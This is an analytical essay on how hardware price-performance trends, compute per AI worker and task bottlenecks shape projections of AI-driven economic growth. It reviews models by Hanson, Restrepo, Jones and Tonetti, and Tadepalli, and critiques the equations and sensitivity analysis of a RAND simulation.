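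Spending's share of the growth has probably fallen since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in computing power sold at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 to account for better chips shows that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year, which is a little over half the total growth on the same scale.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reconstructed the stock of computing power in the United States and found that, for most of the history of computing, it grew almost entirely because the price of a FLOP/s fell. Investment in computers rose much more slowly. The computing power used for AI could grow faster than the total stock by taking a larger share of the market. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022.

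Growth in investment has to slow eventually. Genewein and colleagues say hardware has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while investment has grown 2.5-fold a year for only one decade. At the end of 2025, companies were buying AI chips at a rate of \$240 billion a year. World output is about \$100 trillion. If spending on chips grew 1.7-fold a year, it would reach a tenth of today's output in about seven years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take about four. Buildings and power stations would add to the cost. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, further growth in computing depends mostly on price-performance.

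In a hypothetical projection, spending grows 2.5-fold a year for five years and then 3 percent a year, in line with the economy. Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years on the faster hardware trend, while prices fall 15 percent a year on the slower one. During the five-year boom, spending rises almost 100-fold, while price-performance rises fourfold on the faster trend and 2.3-fold on the slower one. On the slower trend, companies reach the faster trend's year 4 level of computing purchases about five months late. They reach its year 5 level three years late, because the boom ends before purchases catch up. By year 20 the delay is 12 years.

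A projection for 2030 can therefore get the hardware trend badly wrong and still be close, provided investors keep spending. For 2045 it cannot.

Falling prices also have a cost for early buyers. Hanson shows in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) that a computer has to earn the interest on its price plus the drop in its price, since the buyer could have waited. At 5 percent interest, a chip whose price halves every two years has to earn about 40 percent of its price a year. If prices fall 15 percent a year, 21 percent is enough. If both trends start from the same chip price, an AI worker therefore costs more to rent on the faster trend for a little over three years.

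### What growth theory adds

In Hanson's model the hardware trend affects the growth rate of the whole economy. Output depends on labour, computers and other capital, with exponents $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Let $h$ be the rate at which computer prices fall, $g_A$ the growth of general technology and $g_H$ the growth of population. Before machines can replace people, steady growth is

$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma h}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

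Once they can, computers take over the role of labour, and $\alpha$ joins $\gamma$:

$$g = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)\,h}{1-\beta-\alpha-\gamma}$$

Hanson sets $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technology growing at 1 percent and population at 1.5 percent a year. Computer prices halve every two years. Growth then rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. Putting other trends into the same formulas gives:

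| Computer prices | Growth before machine labour | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay constant | 2.9 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Fall 15 percent a year | 3.5 percent | 23 percent |
| Halve every 2.5 years | 4.0 percent | 37 percent |
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3 percent | 45 percent |
| Fall at the newest measured rate | 4.5 percent | 51 percent |

Each extra percentage point in $h$ adds 0.04 points to growth before the change and 1.2 points after it. A forecaster who looked only at past growth would conclude that the hardware trend hardly matters. After the change, ten years of growth at 23 percent makes the economy 10 times as large, while ten years at 45 percent makes it 90 times as large. (These are continuous rates, which compound a little faster than annual ones.)

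In the first row, machine labour adds very little without cheaper computers. Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30 percent with constant hardware prices because they assume higher returns to scale. In their model, doubling every input doubles output, so reinvestment alone can sustain growth, and the cost of an AI worker permanently affects the growth rate. In Hanson's model, doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent, so growth from reinvestment fades, and lasting growth comes from better technology and cheaper computers. Compute per worker in his model affects the date of the change but not the growth rate afterwards. With Hanson's figures, needing ten times as much compute per worker delays the change by about six years.

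Economists disagree about returns to scale, and Hanson's result is sensitive to them. When he raises the three exponents by a fifth, the economy doubles in less than six months instead of 18. If some jobs remain for people only, with an exponent of 0.05, it doubles in 27 months. He assumes diminishing returns so that growth settles at a steady rate instead of accelerating without end. He also fixes the pace of technological progress in advance to keep his estimates conservative. In another version, computers get cheaper as the economy builds more of them, and reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

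Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related result without choosing a particular production function. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work if it has enough compute, and that compute grows without bound. In the simplest case, with AI doing at least part of every kind of work and people of a single skill, output approaches

$$Y = A\,(Q + cH)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's total compute, $H$ the number of people, $c$ the compute that can replace one of them, and $A$ the output from one unit of compute. As $Q$ grows, the human term becomes negligible and output grows at the same rate as compute. Wages settle at $A\,c$, the value of the compute that a worker saves.

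If every task needs ten times as much compute, $c$ rises tenfold and $A$ falls to a tenth. Output from compute also falls to a tenth, but the long-run wage $A\,c$ and the long-run growth rate stay the same. Restrepo does not discuss this case, but it follows from his equations. Wages do change if the compute requirement rises for only some work. Among workers who compete with AI, someone whose hardest task takes ten times as much compute as a colleague's earns ten times as much.

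If AI also does science, growth in Restrepo's model is $1 + 1/\beta$ times the growth of compute, where $\beta$ now measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 2$, growth is 1.5 times that of compute, so an error of one percentage point in the compute trend becomes an error of 1.5 points in projected growth.

Restrepo concludes that AI of this kind need not cause a growth explosion, which would require an explosion in compute. But he takes the growth of compute as given. If the economy instead spends a fixed share $s$ of output on chips, and a dollar buys $p$ units of compute, then output grows at $s\,p\,A$ minus depreciation, ignoring the human term. Doubling price-performance $p$ therefore doubles growth before depreciation. The hardware trend determines how fast growth accelerates, while compute per worker, through $A$, determines how fast the economy is growing at any date.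 Restrepo's steady growth thus depends on assuming that investment in chips does not respond to output, and models with investment choices drop that assumption.

The trend also loses its influence if something other than compute holds automation back. Restrepo distinguishes an economy where tasks aren't automated until there is enough compute from one where they aren't automated until the software exists. In the second, cheaper chips don't bring automation any sooner. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as agency and personality might be running by 2050. He expects demand to limit their number more than compute does. His estimate includes companions and game characters as well as workers, so it is less informative about replacing labour.

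### When the trend runs out

The physical limit that Restrepo cites is too distant to affect a 20-year projection. He puts the economy's present computing capacity at $10^{21}$ FLOP/s and the long-run maximum at $10^{54}$. Reaching the maximum would take 110 doublings, or more than 270 years at 2.5 years each. The estimate of present capacity is already out of date. Epoch AI's sales data imply that chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 alone supply about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s of 16-bit computing at peak speed. The long-run maximum also limits only how much computing could exist, so it is little help in predicting what a unit of it would cost.

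Energy use limits how far the cost of computation can fall. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. An H100 drawing 700 watts uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If an operation has to erase a thousand bits, chips could still become 230,000 times more efficient. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips doubled every three years, so reaching that limit would take more than 50 years. Present methods of making chips could stop improving much sooner, and a trend fitted to past prices would not show this in advance. One source of gains, using fewer bits per number, is nearly exhausted. Chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and two more halvings would reach a single bit.

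Electricity will slow the fall in costs before physical limits do, because energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price-performance. Over four years, an H100 bought for \$28,000 uses about \$2,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 7 percent of its price. If price-performance keeps growing 49 percent a year and energy efficiency keeps doubling every three years, electricity will cost as much as the chip after about 16 years. After 20 years, compute per dollar will have grown about 1,000-fold counting both costs, instead of 2,900-fold counting only the chip. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years instead, including electricity reduces the 20-year gain from 256-fold to about 230-fold.

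A lower limit on chip prices, like the one in Sytsma's model, would have a larger effect. If price-performance could improve only another 100-fold, it would reach that limit in 11.5 years if it grew 49 percent a year, in under 17 years if it doubled every 2.5 years, and in 28 years if prices fell 15 percent a year. After 20 years, the gap between the fastest and slowest trends would be fourfold instead of more than a hundredfold, so the choice of trend would matter much less.

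Once hardware prices stop falling, only better software or more spending can make up for a compute requirement per worker that turns out to be ten times the estimate. If software doesn't improve and spending grows 3 percent a year, that takes 78 years. Economic growth would also slow. In Hanson's model, an economy that had been growing at 45 percent a year would eventually return to about 4 percent.

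## When additional AI workers stop raising output

The calculations so far, like Sytsma's simulation, add AI workers to human ones as if either could do any job. If some tasks still need people, each further AI worker adds less output than the one before. Errors in compute per worker or the hardware trend then affect the output projection less.

To represent this, economists divide work into many tasks and combine them with a constant-elasticity formula:

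$$L = \left(\int_0^1 x(i)^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $x(i)$ is the labour, human or AI, that goes into task $i$, and $L$ is combined labour, which replaces the plain sum in the production function. The parameter $\rho$ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage in another. When $\rho = 1$, it does so fully, and the formula reduces to a sum. When $\rho$ is below zero, the tasks are complementary and every task is essential, just as unlimited bricklaying cannot finish a house that has no wiring. Most studies report the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for complementary tasks.

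### A worked example

Set the human workforce to 1 and spread it evenly over all tasks. AI then takes over a share $a$ of the tasks, with $n$ AI workers for each person who used to do them. The people move to the remaining tasks, which now have $1/(1-a)$ times as many people each. With $\rho = -1$, the formula becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{a/n + (1-a)^2}$$

| AI workers per automated task | Combined labour, half of tasks automated | Nine-tenths automated | All automated |
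|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 52.6 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 91.7 | 1,001 |
| No limit | 4 | 100 | No limit |

In the last column people have no tasks of their own and work alongside AI, so combined labour is $n + 1$.

Each step down the table is a tenfold cut in compute per worker with the same chips. When AI does half the tasks, the first cut raises combined labour 2.5-fold, the second raises it by 18 percent and the third by 2 percent. With capital constant and the labour exponent of 0.65 used earlier, the third cut adds about 1 percent to output. The third cut still raises combined labour by 74 percent when AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, and almost tenfold when it does all of them.

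In the first row, automating more tasks lowers combined labour from 1.33 to 1.10, because people leave the automated tasks before there are enough AI workers to do them well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same formula but lets people return to automated tasks where AI workers are scarce. The two figures then become 1.5 and 1.9, and the first tenfold cut at half automation multiplies combined labour by 2.2 instead of 2.5.

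The hardware trend likewise matters less when people still do some of the tasks. Over 20 years, the slowest and fastest trends in the previous section differ by a factor of about 110 in computing per dollar. If spending is constant, each automated task starts with one AI worker and AI does half the tasks, combined labour ends at 3.7 on the slowest trend and 4.0 on the fastest. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, the figures are 22 and 97. Combined labour differs by nearly the full factor of 110 only if AI does every task.

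This is an example of the Baumol effect. Work that becomes abundant also becomes cheap, so the tasks that improve slowly take a growing share of costs and eventually determine how fast total output grows. In the half-automated case, AI's tasks make up 67 percent of labour costs with one AI worker per task, 17 percent with ten and 2 percent with a hundred. Because the gain from extra AI workers is proportional to this share, 1 percent more of them raises combined labour by 0.67, 0.17 and 0.02 percent respectively.

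That gain falls to half a percent when the ratio of AI workers to people reaches

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

At $\rho = -1$, the AI workforce reaches that point when it is the same size as the human workforce if 50 percent of tasks are automated, 81 times as large if 90 percent are, and 9,800 times as large if 99 percent are. For a US-sized workforce of 165 million, the 90 percent case requires about 13 billion AI workers.

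Compute per worker therefore matters most when AI workers are more than a tiny fraction of the workforce but still scarce on the tasks they can do, and again when almost no tasks still need a person. Between these two stages, combined labour depends mainly on the share of tasks automated and on $\rho$.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI workers, so modellers borrow from studies of how easily machines replace labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that found a mean elasticity of 0.3. It also cites more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. These estimates include the effect of tasks switching from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as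 an upper limit on $\sigma$ and set $\sigma$ at 0.3. Models of AI-driven growth use higher values, ranging from 0.5 to 0.67 according to Tadepalli, with GATE at 0.61.

This difference sounds small but has a large effect on how much labour unlimited AI could add:

| $\sigma$ | $\rho$ | Most combined labour, half automated | Nine-tenths automated | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lower limit | 2 | 10 | Fixed proportions |
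| 0.3 | −2.3 | 2.7 | 27 | Jones and Tonetti |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 100 | Worked example |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 5.9 | 370 | GATE |
| 0.83 | −0.20 | 59 | 760,000 | Top of GATE's range |

The last row applies the formula to an economy with thousands of AI workers per person, which assumes that the elasticity stays constant over a range no one has observed. Economists estimated these elasticities from modest changes in the mix of machines and people.

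Jones and Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, call essential tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output. Part of their evidence is the share of US private business income that goes to computers, which fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI chips, which may reverse the fall.

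They also calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of GDP, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited software would add 2 percent to output at $\sigma = 0.5$ and less than 1 percent at 0.3. Cognitive work might account for a third of GDP. Making all of it free and unlimited would add just under 20 percent to output at $\sigma = 0.3$, 50 percent at 0.5 and almost 240 percent at 0.75.

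In this calculation, the displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the gain at $\sigma = 0.3$ would be nearly 50 percent. Retraining half the workforce that thoroughly would take years, so the lower figure may be closer to the early effect.

### What weak links do to growth over decades

Over longer periods, the share of automated tasks rises. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge what fraction machines performed in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". By this count, automation in US private business rose from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Better machines helped mostly because firms used them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent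 of its later productivity growth.

They then simulate two futures in which research also becomes automated. If machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5 percent a year.

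Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds further automation. Jones and Tonetti approximate this feedback as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + x/(1-\sigma)}{3}$$

where $x$ is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and growth explodes once $\Phi$ exceeds 1. The historical future has $x = 1.7$, so $\Phi$ is just under 1. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts it to 1.3, if nothing else changes. Halving the automation rate instead lowers it to 0.6. An uncertain elasticity and ChatGPT's reading of industrial history therefore decide which kind of future the model produces.

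Hardware progress still matters in this model, but mostly indirectly. Machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people, so faster progress raises the share of tasks that are automated. The worked example holds that share fixed, so it understates the importance of cheap computing where cost limits automation.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

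### Compute and labour in AI research

Computing could become a bottleneck for AI research. If researchers need a fixed amount of computing to test each idea, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily researchers and computing could substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare changes in research compute per employee with changes in the price of computing relative to wages.

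The two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing lead to opposite conclusions. The elasticity is 2.58 when computing is measured as raw power, so extra researchers can easily make up for missing chips. It is −0.10 when computing is measured by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the newest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing are needed in fixed proportions and extra researchers add nothing without more computing. Each experiment needs more computing as the leading models grow, so cheaper chips do not necessarily allow more experiments.

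These estimates rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same in every year, though the second version depends on that number varying. The first version has better data, but its estimate changes when they control for training compute, which should not happen. Neither result is strong enough to settle the dispute.

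Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips can produce explosive progress only if human researchers alone could have done so. They find it fairly implausible that human researchers could have.

Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and asks only whether AI can replace human thinking in research. He divides progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the research output per unit of compute used to run AI on those tasks), which is the reciprocal of compute per worker. For AI progress to keep accelerating without new chips or researchers, both have to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens in 49 percent of the draws in Tadepalli's simulation.

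Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45 percent of the variance in that outcome, and uncertainty about the elasticity between tasks for only 2 percent. The worked example appears to show the reverse because it held the automated share fixed. In Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. In most draws, human bottlenecks therefore ease quickly and the supply of AI labour becomes the constraint. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains accelerates indefinitely, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

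Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole self-improvement loop instead of each bottleneck separately. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 percent since coding agents launched, and that it is rising. The estimate relies on AI engineers' reports of how much faster they work, not on measurements of finished research.

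### Can the economy work around its bottlenecks?

Restrepo expects the bottlenecks to disappear eventually. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. He calls other work, such as craft goods or hospitality, supplementary because an economy could keep growing with a fixed supply of it. He shows that, given enough compute, AI takes over at least part of every type of bottleneck work, because leaving it to a fixed number of people would become too costly.

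In the worked example, with half the tasks automated and 100 AI workers on each, an extra person on a human task adds 2,500 times as much output as an extra AI worker on an automated one. An AI that needed 2,000 times the usual compute to do the remaining tasks would therefore still add more output there than the same compute would add on automated tasks. High compute requirements alone are a weak barrier to automating the remaining tasks once AI workers are plentiful on the others.

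But the argument relies on Restrepo's assumption that AI can do any work with enough compute. He includes even therapy and medical care, where he models people's preference for a human as a higher compute requirement. More compute does not help if the law requires a human signature or if AI cannot do the task at all. His result also describes the economy's eventual state and gives no date for reaching it.

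*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives reasons to expect faster progress. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the most valuable bottlenecks. Coey also suggests treating digital workers as a separate stock that investment can expand, which would ease the shortage of slow-growing human labour.

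However, companies have had reasons to remove bottlenecks since 1950, and productivity in US private business still grew only 1.2 percent a year. Digital workers would raise that rate if they could do tasks that earlier machines could not, so the disagreement is about how quickly the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti still assign 19 percent of tasks to people. That share would take about 38 years to fall to 10 percent if it declined at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, and 16 years at the 4 percent a year in their faster scenario. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

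### How fast physical production could grow

Even if AI and robots did all the work, factories and power stations would take time to build. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's US figures for output and capital, the capital stock could grow at most roughly 29 percent a year before depreciation, even if all output went into new capital.

An economy that produced fewer services and more steel, machinery and electricity could grow faster. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, can be used to calculate the mix that grows fastest. If all labour were automated but there were no other new technology, the US economy could double every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week plants run. These estimates allow for poorer ores and an average delay of six months for buildings. If people continue to consume part of the output, doubling takes roughly one to two years.

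Compute per worker has only a moderate effect on this limit. If labour were free and plants kept today's hours, the economy could double in a little over a year, before allowing for ores and delays. With compute per worker and robot prices both ten times the central estimates, doubling would take just over two years. Growth falls by about half at most, compared with a fivefold fall in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. The fall is larger in their formula because investors can keep adding AI workers in place of other capital. In the input-output calculation, each industry uses a set amount of labour, and the computing to supply it costs little compared with the plant.

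These figures are evidence against the claim that physical production must grow slowly, but they do not rebut the argument about weak links, because they are based on the assumption that machines already do every task, including repairs and construction. They are also averages over whole industries, so they can hide a single slow one, such as advanced chipmaking, that could hold the economy back. If chips keep improving while other equipment does not, computing will still grow faster than factories, and additional AI workers will eventually run short of machines to work with.

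## Which assumptions dominate in RAND's simulation

Sytsma's study for RAND leaves out these bottlenecks. He calls his two futures Tool World, where AI only assists people, and Agent World, where AI also works on its own in production and research.

### The equations

Output in Agent World is

$$Y = K^{0.35}\,\left[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\right]^{0.65}$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital, $A$ technology, $L_H$ the number of human workers and $L_{AI}$ the number of AI workers. The factor $\omega$ is what one AI worker produces relative to one person. Tool World uses the same formula without the AI term.

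Computing hardware is a separate stock, $K_c$. It grows with purchases and shrinks with wear:

$$\dot{K}_c = \frac{s_c\,Y}{P_c} - \delta_c K_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the compute investment share, $\delta_c$ is the depreciation rate, and $P_c$ is the price of compute, which is set to 1 in 2025 and falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor of 0.01. As printed, the equation for ordinary capital does not subtract spending on compute, so buying more compute does not reduce investment in ordinary capital.

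The stock of compute then sets the number of AI workers, $L_{AI} = \chi K_c$. From a "takeoff" year onwards, AI helps to create more AI, which Sytsma represents by raising $\chi$ as hardware gets cheaper:

$$\chi(t) = \chi_0 \left(\frac{P_c(2025)}{P_c(t)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Cheaper hardware therefore increases the number of workers a dollar can support in two ways. The equations imply that a dollar buys 26 times as much compute in 2045 as in 2025, and that each unit of compute supports between 1.4 times (at $\eta = 0.1$) and 26 times (at $\eta = 1$) as many workers. The model represents better software only through this second increase. Even at $\eta = 1$, workers per unit of compute rise by only 18 percent a year, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured a threefold yearly gain from algorithms on fixed tasks.

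New ideas come from research effort $R$:

$$\dot{A} = \lambda\,R\,A^{\phi}$$

In Tool World, $R$ is the number of human researchers multiplied by $1 + \psi_{tool}$, the boost from their AI tools. In Agent World, $R$ is the number of human researchers plus $\psi_{agent}$ times the number of AI researchers. Sytsma sets $\phi$ at 0.45 and chooses $\lambda$ so that technology grows 0.9 percent in the first year.

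He writes that a positive $\phi$ makes each new idea harder to find, but in the printed equation $\phi$ is the exponent on $A$, so a positive value makes each researcher produce more as knowledge accumulates. With $\phi$ below 1, a fixed number of researchers still yields a falling growth rate. Solving the printed equation without AI gives average technology growth of 1.09 percent a year, and reversing the sign of $\phi$ gives 1.00 percent. The report's figure is 1.1 percent, so the simulation probably follows the printed equation.

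### Nine uncertain inputs

Sytsma varies nine inputs and grades the evidence for each.

| Input | Range | His grade |
|---|---|---|
| Saving rate | 20 to 30 percent of output | Well established |
| Compute investment share, $s_c$ | 0.3 to 10 percent of output | Weakly grounded |
| Research boost from AI tools, $\psi_{tool}$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | Weakly grounded |
| AI workers per unit of compute, $\chi$ | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
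| Productivity of an AI worker, $\omega$ | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Productivity of an AI researcher, $\psi_{agent}$ | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of $\chi$ to hardware prices, $\eta$ | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in $\phi$ as AI takes over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

The main text gives compute depreciation as 10 percent a year, but the table of inputs gives 15 percent. By calculation, the lower rate would leave about 18 percent more compute in 2045, a small difference compared with the thousandfold range for $\chi$. The text also gives a range of 1 to 10 for $\psi_{agent}$, while the table and appendix give 1 to 20.

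RAND's simulation uses 1,000 combinations of inputs, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts each input's range into 1,000 slices, takes exactly one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. Ordinary random draws would leave about 37 percent of the slices empty. Sampling the ranges evenly does not affect whether the ranges themselves are right.

### Results

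| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean output in 2045, no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average and 2.6 points faster at the median. Its economy in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Compounding the median growth rates over 20 years makes it only 65 percent larger, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy is several orders of magnitude larger in some runs, and three runs in which it is a thousand times larger would add 3 to the average ratio.

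In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World comes out ahead by around 0.1 points a year. Sytsma's explanation is that these runs have few agents, and those agents are hardly better than people. Another reason may be that human researchers in Agent World lose the boost from AI tools. In the equations, $\psi_{tool}$ appears only in Tool World's research effort, even though Sytsma describes AI as a research tool in both worlds. If Agent World kept the tools, most of these reversals would probably disappear.

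The study does not report what happens when only compute per worker changes, but its median result allows an estimate. If capital and technology are the same in both worlds, the median gap comes entirely from extra labour in production, and AI labour in 2045 equals about 1.2 times the human workforce. Under the same assumption, the gap shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.4 if each AI worker needs ten times the compute, and widens to almost 9 if each needs a tenth. Faster growth also pays for more compute, so the gap would actually widen by more than this.

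Sytsma gives a comparable number. Across his runs, 1 percent more AI agents is associated with growth that is about 0.03 percentage points faster, or 6.9 points for ten times as many agents. This slope cannot apply at the low end, because subtracting 6.9 points from the median run's growth rate would make Agent World shrink.

In RAND's simulation, Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for Agent World's extra output through 2045, depending on how averse to risk the planner is. Bringing the takeoff forward by a year has a median value of 60 percent of GDP, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 20 to 380 percent. All of these values depend on the same speculative inputs.

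### The apparent threshold in research

Growth seems to jump once AI dominates research. Sytsma finds only marginal gains in runs where AI agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. In runs where they make up at least 90 percent, Agent World's growth advantage in 2045 exceeds 30 percentage points a year, though the figure is 25 or more in the report's summary and more than 15 in its introduction. He concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

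Much of this threshold comes from measuring AI research as a share. A 10 percent share means one AI researcher for every nine human researchers, 50 percent means one for every one, and 90 percent means nine for every one. If AI and human researchers are equally productive, going from 10 to 50 percent raises total research 1.8-fold, while going from 50 to 90 percent raises it fivefold. The top group also has no upper limit on AI researchers per human, since a thousand to one is still just under 100 percent. Runs with many AI researchers generally have many AI workers in production too, which raises their growth even if research contributes nothing.

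The report's account of technology in these runs is also hard to follow. The level of technology roughly quadruples by 2045, which requires average growth of about 7 percent a year. But the growth rate supposedly dips below its starting value of 0.9 percent around 2040 and ends at 1.4 times that value, which would be only 1.3 percent a year.

### How the ranking works

Sytsma fits a random forest to the 1,000 runs to find which inputs drive the growth gap. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the runs. Each tree sorts the runs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether $\chi$ is above 0.004, and predicts a run's gap as the average for its group.

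Permutation importance then measures how much the forest's predictions depend on each input. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the runs, so that a run keeps its result but gets, for example, another run's $\chi$. The more this worsens the predictions, the more important the input is.

By this measure $\chi$ matters most. The compute investment share and the research productivity of agents are also highly predictive, and the other inputs contribute much less. Sytsma fits a second forest to predict whether the gap is negative, and the same three inputs stand out. That second ranking rests on only about 20 negative runs. (The text and the note under his chart disagree about which colour of bar belongs to which forest, but since the leading inputs are the same, little depends on it.)

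Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions of permutation importance in the main software packages and showed that these can rank inputs differently. One package also divides each score by its standard deviation, which can make a useless input look important. Sytsma reports normalised scores without naming his software. The most serious problem Bénard and colleagues describe is that correlated inputs can get misleading scores. This should not affect Sytsma's results much, because he samples each input independently.

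### What the ranges contribute

The leading inputs rank in the same order as the widths of the ranges he gave them. The range spans 3.0 orders of magnitude for $\chi$, 1.5 for the investment share, 1.3 for research productivity and 1.0 for productivity in production.

We can calculate how much of the ranking this explains. If output and $\eta$ stay the same, AI labour in production is proportional to $\chi s_c \omega$, and AI research effort is proportional to $\chi s_c \psi_{agent}$. The logarithm of each product is the sum of its inputs' logarithms, so each input contributes its own share of the variance. The shares depend on whether the simulation draws inputs uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten is equally likely, or uniformly on an ordinary scale.

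| | Production, log draws | Production, ordinary draws | Research, log draws | Research, ordinary draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\chi$ | 73 percent | 50 percent | 69 percent | 46 percent |
| $s_c$ | 19 percent | 32 percent | 18 percent | 29 percent |
| $\omega$ | 8 percent | 18 percent | | |
| $\psi_{agent}$ | | | 13 percent | 24 percent |

In every column, the ranges alone rank $\chi$ first and the investment share second. The forest was therefore bound to produce roughly this order unless the rest of the model made the output much more sensitive to one of the inputs. If the range for $\chi$ covered only a factor of ten, with log draws, its share would fall to 23 percent in production and 20 percent in research. The investment share would then rank first in both, and $\chi$ would rank last in research.

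The report specifies a uniform distribution only for the takeoff year and does not say which scale it used to sample $\chi$. On an ordinary scale, 90 percent of the draws for $\chi$ lie above 0.001, in the top one of the range's three orders of magnitude, and the median is 0.005. On a log scale, only a third of the draws lie there and the median is 0.0003, so at the median an AI worker needs 16 times as much compute as on an ordinary scale. The choice of scale therefore affects the median growth gap as well as the ranking.

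The last row of the inputs table, the change in $\phi$, shows the effect of a narrow range. Sytsma calls growth extremely sensitive to this input. A simple regression on his runs suggests that a change of 0.01 moves the growth gap by nearly 1 point near the middle of the range and by up to 3 points towards the ends. Taken literally, the whole range would move the gap by about 6 points, more than the average gap, yet he does not name this input as important.

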